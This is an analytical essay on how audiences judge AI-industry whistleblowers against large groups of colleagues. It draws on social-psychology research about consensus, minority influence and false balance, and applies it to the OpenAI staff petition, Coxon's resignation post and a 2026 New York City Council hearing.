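The research firm Engagious used focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women to test which messengers and stories persuade people. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about it from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, in July and August. The first script told participants to take catastrophic risk seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

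For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". But it gives no sample sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script, which now openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The incident may therefore not explain the whole effect. The messengers in the first script were also chief executives with products to sell, and a researcher who has just given up his job might or might not persuade conservatives better than they did.

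Who is listening matters as well. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave 89 people the same survey before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and nobody raised it. The attendees were not typical of the public, and Soares was not a neutral surveyor. Still, newcomers to the subject may well be the people a lab's insiders could most easily sway, in either direction.

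### Why a long list of names persuades

People often judge a claim by how many sources agree on it, without considering whether those sources are independent. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had participants read several articles that supported the same claim and drew either on different primary sources or on a single one. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the claim either way. They made this mistake even immediately after saying that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

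A reader who makes the same mistake about the OpenAI petition would treat it as 747 separate judgements of Altman.

The mistake seems correctable. Desai, Xie and Hayes suspected that the participants had been unsure whether the original sources were independent. In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), they made the independence clear, and people usually trusted the independent sources more than the repeated one. A reporter could help readers judge a mass letter in a similar way by explaining who wrote it, who circulated it and how many of the signers had ever dealt with the person it was about.

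People also discount a crowd unprompted when they see it as a single group. David Wilder found in *Perception of Groups, Size of Opposition, and Social Influence* (1977) that four people had more influence when presented as two separate pairs than as one group of four. If this holds for mass letters, the petition persuaded readers less than its length would suggest, because everyone who signed it worked for the same company. The signers of the July 2026 letter on slowing AI came from several rival companies, so each signature may have carried more weight.

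### How a few people can move a majority

The classic experiment on minority influence is Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux's *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969). Groups of six women looked at 36 blue slides and named the colour of each aloud. Two women in each group were secretly working for the researchers. When these two called every slide green, the other women said "green" in 8.42 percent of their answers, and about a third of them did so at least once. In groups with no accomplices, 0.25 percent of the answers were "green".

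When the accomplices in Moscovici's experiment said "green" for only 24 of the slides, the other participants followed them in 1.25 percent of answers. Moscovici concluded that a minority needs to be consistent. By that standard, Sutskever was a poor dissenter in November 2023, because he changed sides within days. Coxon and Kokotajlo have been much more consistent.

The effect was small, however, and more than nine in ten answers were still "blue". The accomplices were also wrong, and their consistency made them more persuasive but no more accurate. Likewise, a former employee who has told the same story for three years may have been mistaken from the start. Moscovici and Bernard Personnaz later claimed that a minority could change the colour people saw when they looked away from a slide. Robin Martin tried repeatedly to reproduce that result and reported in 1998 that his results did not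 support it.

*Minority Influence* (Wood, Lundgren and colleagues, 1994) combined 97 studies. It found that minorities had the most effect on people's private answers to questions only indirectly related to the minority's argument, and less effect on public answers and direct questions. So a man who reads Coxon's posts might tell his friends that Coxon is exaggerating and still become more willing to support, say, compulsory testing of new models. That change would not show up in a poll that asked whether he believed Coxon.

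Surprise also affects how carefully people read. In *Majority and Minority Influence* (1994), Baker and Petty varied whether a majority or a minority supported a message, whether participants were likely to agree with it, and whether its arguments were strong or weak. The quality of the arguments mattered more when a majority supported a message that participants were likely to disagree with, or a minority supported one they were likely to agree with. When the level of support was what participants expected, they paid less attention to the arguments.

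Suppose one reader distrusts Altman and another admires him. The first is surprised to learn that nearly all of OpenAI's staff want him back, so she reads the petition closely and may notice that the signers don't call him honest. The admirer expected this and only glances at the headline. He also expected a few people to disagree with Altman, so when a former employee later accuses Altman of lying, he may dismiss the accusation without finding out how detailed it is.

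A dissenter gains a great deal from a single ally. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer, they went along with it about a third of the time. When one other person answered correctly, they gave in only about a quarter as often. Asch's participants could see the lines for themselves, whereas outsiders cannot see what happens inside an AI lab. Even so, Hubinger and Marks probably did more for Coxon's credibility by agreeing with him in public than two more signatures would have done for a petition that already had 745.

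### One guard, and one comment from each side

A single case can shape people's opinion of a whole group, even when they know it is unusual. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, showed participants a videotaped interview with a man who appeared to be either a humane prison guard or a cruel one. The researchers told some participants that he was typical of guards at the prison, told others that he was highly atypical, and told the rest neither. Those who watched the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general, and a warning that he was atypical made little difference.

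People who watch one former researcher describe her lab may form an opinion of the whole staff from her, even if the presenter says most of her colleagues disagree. A likeable current employee could have the same effect in the lab's favour.

But when Zebregs and colleagues combined experiments on health messages in 2015, they found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than personal stories did, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. The Hugging Face story worked well in the focus groups, but it replaced a script containing warnings from three famous men, so the groups didn't compare a story with statistics.

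Journalists often quote one person from each side, which can make a lopsided dispute look even. False balance is coverage that gives two sides equal room despite very unequal numbers or evidence. Derek Koehler tested its effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told all participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of several questions, and some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side.

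Although they could see the complete count throughout, the participants who read the comments thought the experts agreed less. They also distinguished less clearly between questions on which nearly all the experts agreed and questions that split the panel, and were less willing to say the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Imundo and Rapp (2022) found in *When Fairness Is Flawed* that balanced coverage had a similar effect on beliefs about climate change, and that stating where the weight of the evidence lay reduced that effect.

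Because 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the petition, an article about whether employees wanted Altman back should have given his critics roughly 3 percent of the space. Equal room for one signer and one refuser would have misled readers. The same split would not suit an article about his candour, because most of the staff knew nothing about what he had told the directors, whereas the experts on Koehler's panels all had some knowledge of the question. An article about his candour could fairly give Toner and Altman equal room, because both were in the boardroom, and it would mislead readers if it presented the 747 signers as witnesses.

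### Judging a report by its content

Intelligence officers, who routinely assess doubtful reports, seem to rely more on the content than on the source. Under the Admiralty System, which NATO uses, an officer gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content. A report rated B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Under the doctrine, officers should make the two judgements independently.

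*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) reviews evidence that people who rate intelligence reports don't judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. Each rating uses a letter for the source and a number for the information. Of 695 ratings from American field exercises in 1968, 87 percent paired a letter with the matching number, such as A1 or C3, and three quarters of all the ratings were B2.

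In 1975 Samet measured whether the reliability of a source, rated by letter, or the credibility of the content, rated by number, counted for more. He asked 37 officers to assign a probability to each of the 25 combinations of letter and number, leaving out F and 6, which mean "cannot be judged". He also asked about each letter and each number alone. For 35 of the officers, credibility accounted for 76.6 percent of the combined judgement and reliability for 23.4 percent. In another study, 55 officers on an intelligence course rated 40 messages. Credibility accounted for 57 percent of the messages' quality, relevance for 19 percent and directness for 6 percent.

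An officer who relies on credibility may be sensibly relying on corroboration rather than favouring whatever sounds right. In the Admiralty System, a report earns the best credibility rating if other independent sources confirm it and it fits what is already known. Samet's officers were also judging labels rather than actual reports.

A newspaper reader has much less to check a report against, so she may judge a claim mostly by whether it fits what she already believes. If she thinks technology companies cut corners, she will probably believe Leike's complaint about computing power, however many of his colleagues dispute it. If she finds the idea that AI could kill everyone absurd, she may dismiss Coxon even after learning that senior colleagues agree with him. Platformer likewise remarked that the June 2024 whistleblowers' charges felt thin, not that few people had made them.

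People can also favor one of two conflicting sources when both are equally good. *How Do Viewers Synthesize Conflicting Information from Data Visualizations?* (Mantri, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,166 participants. In the first, participants saw two line charts, supposedly from equally reputable institutions, and then drew the relationship they thought the charts showed together. When one line went up and the other went down, people gave more weight to the one that went up. The experiments tested how people read charts, not how they judge witnesses, but they give reason to doubt that someone who hears from one loyal employee and one critic will end up halfway between them.

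### The petition in the news

In November 2023, reporters mostly wrote about OpenAI's employees as one group. Headlines said "nearly all" or "most" of the staff were threatening to quit, and The Irish Times called it a "staff revolt". The headlines were accurate about what the staff had demanded.

Readers who learned that the staff were united behind a demand could easily conclude that they were also united in trusting Altman. Taylor later invited a similar inference when he cited the petition in his reply to Toner. No poll seems to have asked people what they concluded at the time, so it is unknown how many drew this conclusion. Some of the information that would have discouraged it, such as Murati's and Campbell's reasons for signing, became public only in 2026, in sworn testimony.

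### A hundred million views

Coxon drew far more attention than earlier dissenters. On 9 September, the day after he announced his resignation, PBS News Hour reported that his post had more than 70 million views. Axios soon reported over 115 million. Lichtenberg put Leike's May 2024 resignation post at 6.1 million views and Sharma's, from February 2026, at roughly 1 million in its first two days.

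These figures count views rather than people, and many who saw the post will have scrolled past it, so they don't show how many people believed Coxon. But the differences are too large to ignore, and seniority doesn't explain them, since Leike and Sharma had both led teams and Coxon was a little-known engineer.

The public may have been more willing to listen. Lichtenberg points out that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. People already angry with the industry had a reason to share a post by someone who had quit it. The Hugging Face attack in July also gave them a real incident to connect with his warning.

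Coxon was also easier to understand than Sharma, writing that two named companies were gambling with people's lives. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called Sharma's announcement "one of the wackiest letters you'll ever read" and mocked its footnotes and its talk of "CosmoErotic Humanism". Sharma may have been just as worried as Coxon, but a reader could finish his letter without knowing what he thought Anthropic had done wrong.

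Luck may also explain part of the difference. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", an idea from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. An early push, perhaps from a few accounts with many followers, could start a cascade for one post and not for a similar one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or that Sharma was wrong.

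Politicians responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Neither response required believing that Coxon spoke for most of Anthropic's staff.

The objection to Coxon in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) was that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them. That objection would apply just as well, and perhaps better, if every employee had agreed with him. His critics did not generally dismiss him as one unhappy employee among thousands of contented ones. Axios itself thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the insiders, because they see models that the public has not seen. This is a sound reason to listen to them about what those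 models can do, but a weaker reason to accept their forecasts for the end of the decade, which depend on much that nobody has seen yet.

### The jury in Musk v. OpenAI

The jurors who heard Musk's lawsuit might be a good audience to study, because they listened to people who had worked together at OpenAI contradict each other under oath and then had to reach a decision. Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* describes how Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy" and put the former directors' accusations to him. Altman mostly asked Molo to direct him to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. A day earlier, Sutskever had testified that he spent months gathering evidence of what he said was a pattern of deception.

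After less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his lawsuit after the legal time limit, and the judge dismissed the case, as Tabios reported. The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman was honest, and they could have reached this verdict whether or not they believed Murati's and Sutskever's testimony. The verdict is therefore no evidence of whose account they believed, though people who read only that a jury had rejected the case against OpenAI and Altman might think the jurors had weighed the insiders' accounts and preferred his.

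### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from critics and AI company representatives. The critics were Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each sent one representative, and all four testified under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's company did not attend, and the city is taking legal action over its absence, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

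Three former employees and four company representatives testified, so the dispute looked almost even. Nobody knows whether the companies' staff are as evenly divided, because the companies chose their representatives and the critics had already spoken out. Three of the four representatives worked on policy. The fourth, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities in its models. He was probably the best placed of the seven to describe current testing, since the former employees could no longer see it.

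The witnesses also disagreed less than the seating suggested. Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and he and Kokotajlo criticised a culture of moving fast and breaking things. Graham said that getting AI wrong would have "real consequences". KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, representing OpenAI, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none was remotely acceptable.

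Menin called this "flippant at best", and Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, likewise emphasised that the four companies could not quantify the risk. The criticism is a little unfair to Dwyer, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the risk, and Coxon's "more likely than not" was a personal judgement too. Dwyer had also said that a company should not train a model unless it can make an extremely strong case that the model will stay under human control. A council member could have asked to see OpenAI's case for the models it was already training.

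Menin had already said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*), so her irritation does not prove that the former employees had won her over. The council was considering ten bills on AI, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines when a company breaks the law. It would be better evidence if members who were undecided before the hearing voted for these bills and said that the testimony persuaded them.

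### When dissent looks unrepresentative

A dissenter is most likely to look unrepresentative when a large, precisely counted group of colleagues disagrees with her and both sides seem to be answering the same question. Altman's critics had this problem after November 2023. People who remembered that 97 percent of the staff had wanted him back could easily treat the next critic as an exception, especially if they already admired Altman and were not inclined to read the details.

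No large majority had publicly opposed Coxon. Anthropic's staff had not signed a letter defending the company, the colleagues who spoke up mostly agreed with him, and two months earlier more than a thousand people in the industry had asked for a way to slow down. He therefore looked like a spokesman for a large, worried group.

Whether either impression is warranted depends on the question. Readers were right to think that Altman's critics were a small minority on whether he should return that week. But they would be wrong to conclude that the critics were probably mistaken about his honesty, because hardly any of the signers had been in a position to find out. Coxon, meanwhile, may be less typical of Anthropic than he seemed. Most of its employees said nothing in public, and Lichtenberg warns that a cascade can make agreement look far more widespread than it is.

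How large a dissenting minority looks also depends on the group it is compared with. In 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, which suggests an exodus. A journalist could accurately describe the same departures as a tiny share of the company's workforce, which would suggest a few malcontents. Only the safety staff figure is limited to people who had seen the safety work firsthand.
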